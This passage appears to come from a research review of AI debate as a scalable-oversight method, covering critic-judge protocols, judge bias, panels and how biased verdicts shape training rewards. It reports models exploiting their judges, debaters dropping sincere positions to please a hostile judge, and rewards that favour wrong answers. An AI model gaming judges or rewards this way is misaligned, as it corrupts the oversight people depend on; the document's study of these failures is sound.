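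The critic plausibly has to know something the judge doesn't, but there is weaker evidence that the judge also has to check the critic's claims. The judges that improved ended up within 3 points of their critic's own macro-F1, which they could have done by copying the critic. The gpt-oss judge had nothing to gain from its critic, however carefully it checked. In each of the five pairings, the two conditions either both held or both failed, so the results can't show which one matters, and Elasky and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis. Pairing a judge that rarely checks with a much better critic would test it.

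A June 2026 update from the same researchers makes it look more likely that judges copy the critic's verdict. In one pairing, Qwen3.5-122B with Qwen3.5-35B, the judge's recall (the share of cases it correctly identified) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Critics tend to be wrong on harder problems, which explains some of the drop, but the researchers concluded that the judges were probably approving the critic's verdict most of the time, despite being told to verify solutions themselves.

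The update also added mathematics problems, where two of three pairings improved. But one of these gains arose largely because consultancy did badly. The gpt-oss judge had a macro-F1 of 0.750 when it saw only the solution, 0.682 after the proposer defended it and 0.746 after a debate, so the critic did little more than reverse the drop caused by the defence. The proposer had written the solution itself, which shows that even a model defending its own answer can mislead a judge. The gains on the puzzles are more substantial. For the Gemini pairing, macro-F1 rose from 0.719 with the solution alone to 0.906 after a debate.

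### Adversarial debate or assisted grading

The researcher who questioned macro-F1 also objected, more basically, that a protocol in which nobody has to disagree is assisted grading, not adversarial debate. Research on scalable oversight, the supervision of systems more capable than their supervisors, has to test what happens when a model is trying to win with a false answer, and a critic that gives its honest opinion doesn't test that.

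The researchers agreed that their protocol was not adversarial. They chose it partly because it allows a fair comparison with open consultancy, where no model has to defend an answer it didn't choose. They planned to train models with both this protocol and the traditional zero-sum version.

The results support the objector's description. A single opening statement from the critic worked as well as a full debate, and the two led to the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases on the successful pairings. The exchange of arguments, which is supposed to expose a liar, contributed almost nothing. The protocol is still just as useful for labelling solutions, but the gains are not evidence that lies are harder to defend than to refute.

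### What each arrangement gives up

Suppose a model writes 100 solutions, 70 right and 30 wrong. A critic that can choose whether to object challenges 18 of the wrong ones and 5 of the right ones. About 78% of its objections (18 out of 23) are to wrong solutions, so the judge can treat an objection as evidence of an error before considering its content. But the critic leaves the other 12 wrong solutions unchallenged. A critic that always has to object challenges all 30 wrong solutions, along with the 70 right ones. Only 30% of its objections are to wrong solutions, and the judge has to identify those from the content of the objections.

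The unchallenged errors are a problem when the critic and the proposer are the same model. A model that makes a mistake while writing a solution may make it again while checking, and Elasky and colleagues found that their critics' errors were mostly approvals of wrong solutions. Judges that follow the critic will approve those solutions too. A critic from a different developer might catch more of these errors without being forced to disagree, but all five pairings used models from the same family.

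Training could penalize errors that both models make, but only if someone notices them. The paper describes a possible reward scheme in which the proposer and critic get nothing when they agree, unless both are wrong, in which case both are penalized. Without an answer key, the judge would have to find the error after both models had agreed on the answer.

Models rewarded for winning may stop choosing the side they believe. Carro and colleagues' models often abandoned their measured positions when they expected a hostile judge, and a critic trained on verdicts could learn to take whichever side the judge tends to favour. Kenton and colleagues' experiment could not detect this because its debaters could not choose their sides. In the discussion of those results, Roger asked for an experiment that could detect it by training a consultant to be convincing and checking whether it learns to defend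 answers it thinks are wrong.

Whether it works better to assign a critic to object or to leave it free to agree probably depends on how easily the judge can check an objection. If the critic has to give an input on which a program fails, the judge can run the program on that input. Assigned opposition then adds challenges, and an insincere one takes up little more than the time needed to test it. If the judge can't check, as with a long proof or a moral argument, an assigned critic produces a plausible objection to every correct answer. A critic that is free to agree then gives the judge better information, except about mistakes it shares with the proposer.

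## How the judge's own beliefs affect the score

A debate judge may have to decide which answer is right, or how well each side argued. Prior knowledge helps with the first task, since a judge who knows that 1,001 is not prime should reject the claim that it is, however good the argument for it sounds. But the same judge should still be able to say that the argument was clear and well organised, because a rating that changes when the judge knows the answer no longer measures how well that side argued.

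In their 2025 experiment, Carro and colleagues told the debate judge to remain objective, but such an instruction may not keep a judge's own beliefs out of its verdicts. The problem also arises with people. Durmus and Cardie (2019), in *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion*, pointed out that research on online debates had concentrated on the debaters' language, although psychologists had shown that readers' prior beliefs matter too.

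### Rating the conclusion instead of the argument

Zahraei and colleagues had 15 models rate how persuasive arguments were on a scale from 1 to 7. Their dataset contains 27,756 arguments about 1,263 claims, of which 473 are matters of opinion, 442 are misinformation and 348 are harmful, such as stereotypes about social groups.

Some of the arguments are single sentences that give no reasons. One states that drinking bleach can cure COVID-19, and a model gave it 1 out of 7. When the researchers changed "can" to "cannot", the score rose to 6, and the model praised the sentence for relying on evidence and scientific consensus, although it cites neither. Human raters gave both versions a 1.

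All the models rated the negated versions of harmful and false claims higher than the originals. On harmful claims, the average gap ranged from 0.78 points for Qwen3-4B to 2.56 for Aya Expanse 8B. The largest gap, 3.4 out of a possible 6 points, came from Tulu-3 on misinformation. A bare assertion that matched a model's training could score higher than a well-written argument against it.

Tulu-3's developers released versions from several stages of its training, so Zahraei and colleagues could see when the gap grew. On misinformation, the gap was 2.44 points after the model had learned from example answers. It rose to 3.29 after direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and was 3.14 after a final stage of reinforcement learning. The researchers attribute the growth to the training data rather than the training method, but the preference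 stage changed both, so this comparison can't show which was responsible.

The researchers tried four prompts, including one that told the model to judge the rhetoric whether or not it agreed. None of them removed the gap on harmful claims or misinformation. Instructions to ignore agreement widened the gap in 35% to 43% of conditions, which is roughly what one would expect if they had no effect and the scores varied a little by chance.

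Zahraei and colleagues read the models' explanations for scoring bare assertions 5 or higher. In 88% of cases, the explanation mentioned the lack of evidence but still justified the high score, usually on the grounds that the statement was generally accepted. Another 11% referred vaguely to experts or studies that were not in the statement, and 1% cited specific ones that were made up. *BiasScope* (2026), a study of bias in model judges, describes a related tendency called fallacy-oversight bias, in which a judge rewards a correct conclusion and overlooks flaws in the reasoning.

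Zahraei and colleagues also tested longer texts. They gave models well-written essays with the same structure but different conclusions, and debates in which both speeches had the same structure. They swapped the speakers' positions to check that speaking order wasn't the cause. This table shows the average advantage, in points, of the acceptable side on harmful claims:

| Model | One-sentence claims | Essays | Debate speeches |
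|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.86 | 3.40 | 2.22 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.57 | 2.76 | 2.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.68 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 1.83 | 0.76 | 0.36 |

The four models had similar gaps on one-sentence claims but very different ones on essays and debates. Llama and OLMo apparently relied less on their own views when they had an argument to assess. But when OLMo was asked to explain its reasoning before scoring the debates, its gap rose from 0.36 to 2.86 points.

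Two speeches with the same structure can differ in quality. A speech for a false claim may have to cite false evidence, and a judge could fairly mark it down for that. The one-sentence claims don't have this problem because they cite no evidence.

### Truth or training

One defence of these judges is that their scores reflect whether the claims are true. Bleach doesn't cure COVID-19, and a judge choosing the right answer should reject the claim that it does. "Persuasive" is also ambiguous, since an informed reader is more likely to accept a true statement than a false one.

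Another test by Zahraei and colleagues shows how a prior belief can help. They gave models a document supporting a false claim and counted how often the models rejected the claim anyway. They report that Gemma 2 9B did so 90% of the time and OLMo-3 7B 19% of the time. They treat this as bias because the models overrode the document, but rejecting a false claim despite a supporting document is useful in a judge that is meant to find the right answer.

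A judge's preference for claims it believes can't be defended as accuracy when truth doesn't explain the difference in its ratings. Gemma 2 9B gave 7 out of 7 to the statement that Black people should be allowed to own property, but 1 to the same statement about white people. GPT-4o mini gave "Atheists are moral" 5 and "Jews are moral" 2.

To separate the effects of truth and training more thoroughly, the researchers invented a person, Dr. Soriel Anvik. They trained one copy of OLMo-3 7B on 1,002 documents praising Anvik and another on 836 documents criticising Anvik. After training on the praise, the score for "Soriel Anvik is smart" rose from 1 to 6, and the score for a strong argument against Anvik fell from 7 to 1. After training on the criticism, the score for "Soriel Anvik is a criminal" rose from 1 to 7. Anvik doesn't exist, so neither copy could have become more accurate about the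 real world.

These examples are extreme, as the average shifts were between 1.0 and 1.7 points. The starting scores were also erratic, with a 1 for "smart" and a 7 for "compassionate", although neither sentence contains a reason. The training was unusually heavy, with 40 passes through the praise and up to 500 through the criticism. The experiment shows that training can cause this kind of bias, but not how much of the gap on real claims comes from it.

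Someone who had read a thousand tributes to Anvik might also find "Anvik is honest" easier to believe. That would be reasonable, but it would still be a mistake to rate the sentence as well argued.

### Why wins and quality ratings point in opposite directions

The wins that Carro and colleagues found for belief-consistent arguments could reflect either the debaters' beliefs or the judge's. In the debate test, the speeches were matched so that no debater's belief could affect the result, and the judges still scored one side higher. A judge's own views can therefore produce the same pattern of wins. Telling Claude 3.5 Haiku to remain objective probably did little to prevent this, since similar instructions failed in Zahraei and colleagues' tests.

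The size of the effect is unknown. The gaps in the debate test varied sixfold between models, so we can't use them to estimate how biased Claude 3.5 Haiku was. They were also measured on harmful claims, whereas Carro and colleagues used questions without an agreed answer. Some of those questions nearly have one, though, and models have probably learned to reject bribery as firmly as drinking bleach. Researchers could measure the judge's bias directly by giving it matched speeches for "yes" and "no" on each of the 145 questions.

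The quality ratings are harder to explain by the judge's own beliefs, because GPT-5-chat preferred arguments against positions it probably held. In the essay test, models marked down good writing when they rejected its conclusion. If GPT-5-chat has the same bias, the real difference in quality is larger than it appears from its choices, because the bias counted against the arguments it preferred.

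GPT-5-chat may also be less biased than the mostly small models that Zahraei and colleagues tested. The task may matter too. GPT-5-chat chose between two arguments on a named criterion, such as clarity, and its agreement with a position may influence that choice less than it would influence a single score for persuasiveness.

A different bias could have helped the belief-contrary arguments. *BiasScope* describes authority bias, in which a judge rewards phrases such as "studies show" without checking whether the evidence is relevant or true. If models cite more studies when they defend unpopular answers, the bias would raise those arguments' ratings for evidence.

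Researchers could help to choose between these explanations by showing GPT-5-chat bare one-sentence answers to each of the 145 questions and asking which answer is clearer and better supported. If it favoured the answers that the debaters believed, its own views would have pushed the scores in the opposite direction from the published result, so they could not have caused it.

### People before and after a debate

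In a study published in October 2026, Carro and colleagues tested whether debate helps judges who start out with the wrong answer. The study had 507 human judges and covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about.

One topic was supersonic aircraft. Each person first said whether they thought humans had built reliable ones. The researchers called those who held the true general belief "grounded" and the others "erroneous", and kept the groups about equal. Each person then chose between two specific statements: that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or that it only funded exploratory research and gave up. The second statement is false but fits the false belief that humans had not built reliable supersonic aircraft, so people with that belief were likely to start on the wrong side.

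The judges then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each limited to 100 words per turn, and chose again. The debaters had to argue in line with the general beliefs. The debater defending the false statement therefore argued that a government can't ban something that doesn't exist, while its opponent pointed to the Concorde's commercial flights.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
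| Human judges | 92 | 80 |
| Correct before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Correct after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |

The gain from debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028), although it is based on 92 of the 507 people. Of the 54 who started with the wrong answer, 35% changed it, compared with 11% of the 38 who started with the right one, so the gain was not just random switching.

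Consultancy changed more minds, but people who started with the right answer switched at about the same rate as those who started with the wrong one (about 44% and 41%). Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, so consultancy made people surer without making them more accurate.

However, debate did not make the judges reliable. They ended with 53 of 92 answers right, and someone flipping a coin would do at least that well about 9% of the time, so their final accuracy is hard to distinguish from chance. People with the false general belief improved from 20% to 44%, so most of them were still wrong. Neither group's improvement was significant on its own.

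Another 89 people read a debate on one subtopic and then answered a question about a related one. Their accuracy was 50.6% on the question before the debate and 58.4% on the one after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit of reading a debate carries over to related questions, because these judges ended up about as accurate as those who answered the debated question. But the result is also consistent with these judges being anywhere from 13 points less accurate to 15 points more accurate.

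Judges who were highly confident after reading a debate were more likely to be right. Among all judges who read a debate and answered the debated question, including those who later joined discussion groups, 61% were right. Among those who reported a confidence of at least 85, 75% were right, but they made up only 28% of the judges.

### Models with true and false starting beliefs

Model judges usually knew the answers already, which left debate little room to help. To create judges that started out wrong, Carro and colleagues put a false general belief in the instructions. The table shows accuracy before and after a debate:

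| Judge | No belief supplied | False belief supplied |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% → 90.4% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 6.1% → 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 3.5% → 20.2% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.9% | 17.7% → 26.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 79.0% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% → 47.5% | 11.3% → 17.5% |

Without a supplied belief, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. Gemma's large decline was mostly due to the order of the arguments rather than the content of the debates. The model was right 68% of the time when the correct side's argument came first and 27% when it came second. Other small models also favoured the argument they read first, while Claude Sonnet 4 showed no clear preference for the first or second argument.

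Debate moved Claude Sonnet 4 further toward a belief it had been given, and consultancy moved it away. Debate raised its accuracy from 91% to 93% when the belief was true and lowered it from 13% to 8% when the belief was false. Consultancy lowered its accuracy from 92% to 75% with a true belief and raised it from 11% to 21% with a false one. Claude seems to have found support for its assigned belief when it read both sides, and to have deferred to the consultant when it read only one.

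These results may reflect how models follow instructions more than how they change beliefs. The prompt instructed model judges to answer from the assigned perspective, but also to change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge that kept a false answer may have given more weight to the first instruction. The human judges had no such instruction, and their general beliefs matched their specific answers 67% of the time, compared with 87% for the models.

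### Panels and weighted votes

If individual judges are unreliable, a group may do better. Suppose three judges decide independently and each is right with probability p. The majority is then right with probability

3p² − 2p³

If three judges vote independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time, but if each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 35% of the time. Voting therefore strengthens the judges' existing tendency, so it can't correct a false belief that most of them share.

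Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate, and calculated how each group would have voted. Majority voting gave the right answer in 31 groups (43.1%) before the debate and 45 (62.5%) after it. Weighted voting, which adds up the judges' confidence in each answer so that one confident judge can outvote two less confident ones, gave the right answer in 33 groups (45.8%) before the debate and 47 (65.3%) after it.

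Weighted voting was the most accurate human protocol, but it was right for only two more groups than a simple majority, and it had the same lead before anyone had read the debate. The people in these groups never voted together, so the figures don't show how a real panel would behave. After reading the debate, some participants did discuss it with one another and then answered again. They became more confident, but their accuracy barely changed (63.0% to 62.2%).

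Weighting votes by confidence helped model judges less, and none of the voting protocols produced a significant gain for them. Models reported about 10 points more confidence when an answer matched the belief in their instructions, but only 3.5 points more when it was correct. Their confidence therefore mostly reflected the belief they had been given. Increasing the panel from three judges to seven did not significantly improve its final accuracy either.

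In some panels, the judges discussed the debate before giving a final answer. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 started with one general belief and a third started with the opposite one. The judge in the minority after the debate changed its answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority.

Outvoted judges seemed more likely to give in when they were right, even though judges with the true belief had reported higher confidence. Those with the true belief abandoned the correct answer in 25.8% of cases, while those with the false belief adopted it in 17.7%. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. Carro and colleagues suggest that this result could challenge the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

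This is weak evidence against the premise. The difference in the three-judge panels was not statistically significant, and it reversed when the panels mixed different models and demographic personas. In mixed panels of seven, 11.1% of outvoted judges with the true belief gave in, compared with 27.8% of those with the false belief. If false positions were inherently more persuasive, mixing the judges should not have reversed the result. The researchers acknowledge that the judges with the false belief may just have followed their instructions more strictly.

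Discussion also raised accuracy in the mixed panels of seven, from 58.3% to 64.3%. Different models may make different mistakes, so they can correct one another. But the personas could also have caused the improvement, because the researchers introduced them at the same time.

Forcing three copies of Claude to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Part of this drop comes from the scoring, because Carro and colleagues counted panels that never agreed, about 16 of them, as wrong. Only 24 panels went from right to wrong, so most of those may have failed to agree rather than been persuaded of a wrong answer.

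### Mainstream and skeptical judges

An earlier experiment used a subject on which people hold stronger views. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 skeptics. The participants judged 121 factual claims in 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy in consultancy went from 61.4% to 60.0%. The paper's summary gives debate's advantage over consultancy as 15.2 points for judges with mainstream beliefs and 4.7 points for skeptics. Compared with their initial accuracy, both groups gained about 7 points from debate. The advantages differ because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate (63.4% to 55.9%) and skeptics more accurate (59.3% to 64.3%). Debate's 4.7-point advantage among skeptics was not statistically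 significant.

In consultancy, judges who started with the right answer gave it up about half the time when the consultant argued for the wrong one.

| | Rahman and colleagues | Carro and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | COVID-19 claims | Unfamiliar science and technology |
| Debaters | GPT-4o, with reference sources | Claude Opus 4.5, without supplied sources |
| Judge's role in debate | Could question the debaters | Only read the debate |
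| Debates per person | 8.8 on average | One |
| Initial accuracy, true or mainstream belief | 64% | 62% |
| Initial accuracy, false or skeptical belief | 62% | 20% |

The last two rows matter most. In Rahman and colleagues' study, skeptics started out almost as accurate as people with mainstream beliefs, because a person's general view of the pandemic doesn't determine how they judge most specific claims. For example, someone who trusts masks may wrongly reject the true claim that homemade cloth masks filter less well than surgical ones. In Carro and colleagues' study, a false general belief led most people to the wrong specific answer, so the study tested more directly whether debate can overcome a false belief.

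Rahman and colleagues also gave GPT-4o personas that matched the participants' demographics and beliefs about COVID-19. These judges were right in 78.5% of debates when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they didn't. Human judges were right in 70.1% of debates, and GPT-4o without a persona was right in 69.8%.

It is unclear why the personas helped. GPT-4o agreed with the people it was imitating 66% of the time with a persona and 68% without one, so the personas did not make it judge debates more like them. Two judges who were right 70.1% and 78.5% of the time would agree on about 61% of claims even if their mistakes were unrelated. In Carro and colleagues' study, models with supplied beliefs did no better than people overall. The researchers suggest that the results may differ because supplied beliefs override what a model already knows to different degrees.

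### Models as substitutes for human judges

Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, compared models with people on real attempts at persuasion from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly mark the replies that change their minds. Eight models played the original poster and judged replies from 3,016 pairs, each containing one successful reply and one unsuccessful one. The models judged each reply separately.

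The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of replies on which the model's response matched the poster's, and p_e is the share that would match if the model were guessing. Half the replies had succeeded, so p_e is 0.5. The models' kappas ranged from 0.079 to 0.178, so the models matched the poster's response only 54% to 59% of the time.

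This comparison may be too harsh on the models. Each label records the response of one person, who may not have read every unsuccessful reply, and another person might not have predicted that response much better. But the models also systematically favoured replies that stayed close to the original post, while people were more often persuaded by replies that introduced new content. The models agreed with one another considerably more than with people, so a panel of different models could be nearly unanimous and still misjudge what would persuade a person.

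## When a biased verdict makes a biased reward

Judges can agree with one another and still be wrong, because judgments can be consistent without being valid. Consistency is how much repeated judgments of the same question agree. Validity is how well a score measures what it is meant to measure, such as whether an answer is correct or how well a debater argued.

Suppose a judge always picks "no" on a moral question, whoever is arguing and whatever they say. Its verdicts are consistent, but they don't measure argument quality, since a brilliant case for "yes" gets the same score as an incoherent one. They could still be a valid measure of the right answer if that answer is "no".

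Real judges can also be both highly consistent and heavily biased. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 model judges. Two of them, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored above 0.95 on test-retest reliability, which measures how well a judge agrees with itself on repeated items. The researchers also showed each pair of responses in both orders, so an unbiased judge would pick each position half the time. Qwen missed an even split by 19 percentage points and Gemini by 12.5. Validity also depends on the task. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 at matching experts' preferences but twentieth at identifying objectively correct responses.

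Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, split validity into stability, which means keeping a verdict after an edit that doesn't affect the correct verdict, and sensitivity, which means changing it after an edit that does. A judge that always gives the same verdict is perfectly stable but has no sensitivity. The researchers had seven models judge whether scientific claims went further than their evidence. When set to be about equally stable, the models kept their verdicts after 94.5% of irrelevant edits but changed them after only 31.9% of relevant ones.

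The relevant edits depend on what the judge is supposed to measure. Replacing a good argument for "no" with a poor one should change a rating of the argument, but it doesn't change the right answer. The judge's consistency in Carro and colleagues' 2025 experiment therefore can't show on its own whether the judge was good at rating arguments or at finding the right answer.

Averaging eight verdicts per reward, as Kenton and colleagues did in 2026, makes the reward less noisy but not more valid. If a judge picks "no" 80% of the time because it is biased toward that answer, the average of eight verdicts will usually be closer to 80% than a single verdict would be, but it will still reflect that bias.

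The effect of a judge's bias depends on what developers do with the verdicts. The four cases that follow are illustrations with invented numbers.

### Case 1: comparing models

A debater wins 80% of its debates when it defends the answer the judge favours and 30% when it defends the other one. Averaged over both sides, its win rate is 55%, slightly ahead of its opponent's. Without the swap, its win rate depends on how often it happens to get the favoured side. If that share is f,

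win rate = 0.3 + 0.5f

The debater's win rate can be anywhere from 30% to 80%. If it gets the favoured side in fewer than 40% of its debates, it wins less than half overall and looks like the weaker of the two.

Swapping sides corrects the ranking of debaters, but it can understate the difference in skill between them when the judge strongly prefers one answer. A debater with a 100-point Elo lead wins 64% of the time on a question where the judge has no preference. If the judge's preference adds 400 points to one side, the same debater wins 95% of the time on that side and 15% on the other, for an average of only 55%.

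Experimenters can also accidentally fail to swap the models' sides. In Carro and colleagues' sequential debates, the model that opened chose which answer to defend, and its opponent defended the other. The opponent then opened the return debate and chose in the same way. If the two models chose different answers, each defended the same answer in both debates, and a judge with a fixed preference for one answer would give the same model both wins. Carro and colleagues acknowledge this but don't report how often it happened, which is another reason to give their simultaneous debates more weight.

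### Case 2: training with assigned sides

Suppose the verdicts are used as rewards, 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and the experimenter still assigns the sides. Many training algorithms subtract an average, called a baseline, from each reward. They make a response more likely if the result is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained models to play games against themselves and kept a separate average for each game and role. In tic-tac-toe, for example, moving first is an advantage that has nothing to do with how well the model plays. The equivalent in debate is a separate average for each question and side:

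| Assigned side | Average reward | Adjusted reward for a win | Adjusted reward for a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge's favourite | 0.8 | +0.2 | −0.8 |
| The other side | 0.3 | +0.7 | −0.3 |

The adjusted rewards average zero on both sides, so the debater gains nothing from getting the popular one.

Even without this step, the constant advantage would not push training in a particular direction. A model assigned to defend "no" can't switch sides in response to a bonus, and every argument it could make for "no" gets the same bonus. *GameSmith* (2026), another self-play study, uses the same principle that subtracting a quantity that doesn't depend on the player's move leaves the average direction of training unchanged. The subtraction matters because training uses a limited number of samples, in which the constant advantage acts as noise. Without it, Liu and colleagues' models stopped writing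 out their reasoning after about 200 training steps.

The same applies to the advantage a model has when it defends a position it believes. A model that argues better for "no" because it believes "no" will have a higher average reward on that side, and subtracting that average cancels the difference. This advantage, the main result of the 2025 experiment, therefore need not distort training with assigned sides if developers keep a separate average for each side.

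Subtracting an average can't make a lopsided question informative, however. If a debater wins with probability p, the variance of its reward is

p(1 − p)

which is 0.25 at a 50% win rate and only 0.0475 at 95%. Suppose the algorithm samples eight arguments for the same side and compares each reward with their average. At a 95% win rate, all eight arguments win about 66% of the time. Every reward then equals the average, and the model learns nothing. At a 50% win rate, all eight get the same verdict less than 1% of the time.

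In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that low reward variance makes this kind of training slow, however accurate the reward is. The minimum training time in their proof grows with the inverse cube root of the variance, so a fivefold drop in variance raises that minimum by a factor of about 1.7, other things being equal. Their experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters supported the theory.

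The theory concerns differences between the rewards for different responses, whereas p(1 − p), the total variance of the verdicts, also includes chance variation in the judge's decisions. If the judge tossed a coin, the variance would be 0.25 and there would be nothing to learn. If half the arguments are good and win 70% of the time, and half are poor and win 30%, the variance is again 0.25, but only 0.04 comes from the arguments and 0.21 from the judge's inconsistency. Averaging several verdicts on each argument reduces the 0.21.

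Subtracting the average also doesn't remove the judge's bias toward certain styles of argument. Suppose the judge favors confidence, so that on the unpopular side, careful arguments win 25% of the time and confident ones win 35%. Subtracting the average of 30% leaves −0.05 for the careful arguments and +0.05 for the confident ones, so training makes confident arguments more common. Using a separate average for each question and side can't remove this bias, because arguments for the same side of the same question can still differ in style.

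### Case 3: training with chosen sides

If the debater can choose its side, the 50-point gap rewards it for choosing the side the judge favours. Let q be the probability that the model picks that side. Its average reward is 0.3 + 0.5q, so picking the favoured side earns 0.5(1 − q) more than average and picking the other side earns 0.5q less. At q = 0.5, these differences are +0.25 and −0.25. Training raises q until the model nearly always picks the favoured side.

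The calculation doesn't include which answer is true. Suppose the judge's favourite is right on 70% of questions, the model initially chooses the right answer on 85%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Training the model to always choose the judge's favourite would raise its win rate from 62% to 80% and lower its accuracy from 85% to 70%. Models may not need much training to do this, since Carro and colleagues' models already tended to switch sides when they expected a hostile judge.

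A defender of debate could reply that the gap shouldn't be the same on every question, because a true answer is easier to defend. Let t be the number of points that truth adds to a side's win rate, and s the number that the judge's preference adds. When the judge prefers the false answer, choosing the true one gives a higher win rate only if t is greater than s, so truth's advantage has to be larger than the judge's bias.

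Developers could subtract a separate average for each side here too, but this would break the condition in *GameSmith* because the model now chooses its side. Both sides would have an average adjusted reward of zero, which would remove the model's incentive to choose the right answer along with its incentive to choose the judge's favourite.

### Case 4: training on correctness labels

A judge can also label a single answer right or wrong, as in Elasky and colleagues' experiment. If the reward is 1 when the judge accepts the answer, the average reward for right answers is the true-acceptance rate, and the average for wrong answers is the false-acceptance rate. The direction of training depends on the difference:

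J = true-acceptance rate − false-acceptance rate

| Question | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | J | Average reward if half the answers are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge has no strong prior belief | 0.8 | 0.3 | +0.5 | 0.55 |
| The truth conflicts with the judge's prior belief | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.55 |

When J is −0.1, wrong answers get higher rewards than right ones, so training makes wrong answers more common. The average reward is 0.55 in both rows, so a developer watching only the average couldn't tell the two situations apart.

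Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed training with faulty rewards of this kind. In their mathematical model, the share of wrong answers to a question falls toward zero when J is positive and rises toward 100% when J is negative. When J is zero, training has no consistent direction. The researchers then trained a small language model on Python problems with deliberately corrupted rewards, and its accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative. Their analysis implies that, as long as J stays positive, errors in the reward slow training but don't change its final result.

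A ten-point increase in either error rate lowers J by 0.1, so the formula doesn't support Elasky and colleagues' view that wrongful acceptances are more harmful because wrongful rejections only withhold a reward. Once the algorithm subtracts an average, withholding rewards from right answers makes wrong answers look better by comparison. In Rad and colleagues' analysis, wrongful rejections also slow the last stage of training, when few wrong answers remain.

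Some experiments have found judges with a J close to zero. In Khan and colleagues' consultancies, model judges believed correct consultants only 8 points more often than incorrect ones, so J was 0.08. In a debate between a true and a false answer, the true side wins with probability a, the judge's accuracy, and the false side with probability 1 − a, so the equivalent gap is 2a − 1. In Carro and colleagues' 2026 study, people with a false general belief were right 20% of the time before a debate and 44% after it, so the gap rose from −0.60 to −0.12. Rewards based on the final verdicts would still have favoured the false side, although the sample was too small to rule out a positive gap.

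J can be positive on average but negative on some questions. If J is +0.5 on 80% of questions and −0.1 on the rest, the average is +0.38, yet the reward favours wrong answers on one question in five. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), which studies faulty automatic checks used as rewards, reports results in three model families that match the predicted effect of J's sign, and warns against relying on averages to check reward quality. Kenton and colleagues tracked their judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which always has the same sign as J. They calculated it across many questions at once, so it could stay positive while the reward favoured wrong answers to some of them.

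### Win rate or rated quality as the reward

Carro and colleagues' two measures would produce different rewards, and the difference matters most when models choose their sides. Suppose a model wins 60% of its debates when it defends its measured position and 40% when it defends the opposite one, while an evaluator of argument quality prefers its belief-contrary arguments 55% of the time. A developer combines the two scores, giving a weight of w to winning and 1 − w to quality. The advantage of choosing the measured position is then

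0.20w − 0.10(1 − w) = 0.30w − 0.10

Training favours the side the model believes if winning has more than a third of the weight in the reward, and the side the model rejects if winning has less. The developer's choice of weight would therefore decide which side the model learns to defend, regardless of which answer is right.

When sides are assigned and each side has its own average, both preferences for a side cancel out. Only the ranking of arguments for the same side then matters. The 2025 experiment doesn't show whether the two measures rank those arguments differently, because GPT-5-chat always compared arguments for opposite sides. A quality reward would be safer if the evaluator compared two arguments for the same side of the same question, because its preference for one answer could not affect the choice.

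Having the judge compare responses doesn't prevent judge hacking. When Kenton and colleagues rewarded the better of two mathematics solutions, the model learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge was given one solution at a time. They attribute this to the judge's preferences for things other than correctness. They also warn that distinguishing sound reasoning from persuasive writing may be much harder for judges on subjective questions.

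One advantage of win rate over a quality rating of a single argument is that a debate opponent has a reason to point out invented statistics. The judge still has to recognise that the objection is right.

### Telling judges what the debaters believe

Carro and colleagues (2025) propose telling human judges about the advantage of belief-consistent arguments, but their proposal doesn't specify how judges should use this information. Judges rating the arguments should presumably discount the side the model believes, since part of its advantage comes from the belief. But if they are looking for the right answer, they should lean toward that side, because a capable model's belief is evidence about the answer.

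A general warning doesn't help with either task unless the judge also knows which side the model believes. Discounting whichever side sounds more persuasive would also penalise good arguments.

In training with assigned sides, lowering the score of the side the model believes would help little, even if the judge knew which side that was. Subtracting the average score for each question and side already removes that side's advantage, using a measured amount instead of a guess. If the judge also takes a fixed amount off one side's scores, that side's average falls by the same amount, so the subtraction cancels the judge's adjustment.

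Judges who lean toward the side the model believes could be more accurate overall but make the reward more dangerous. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model is right on 85% of questions. Judges who don't know what it believes reach the correct verdict 70% of the time, whether or not the model is right. Judges who know what it believes reach the correct verdict 90% of the time when the model is right and 30% when it is wrong. Their overall accuracy is 81% instead of 70%. But on the questions the model gets wrong, the reward for the true side minus the reward for the false side falls from +0.4 to −0.4, so training would reinforce the model's mistakes.

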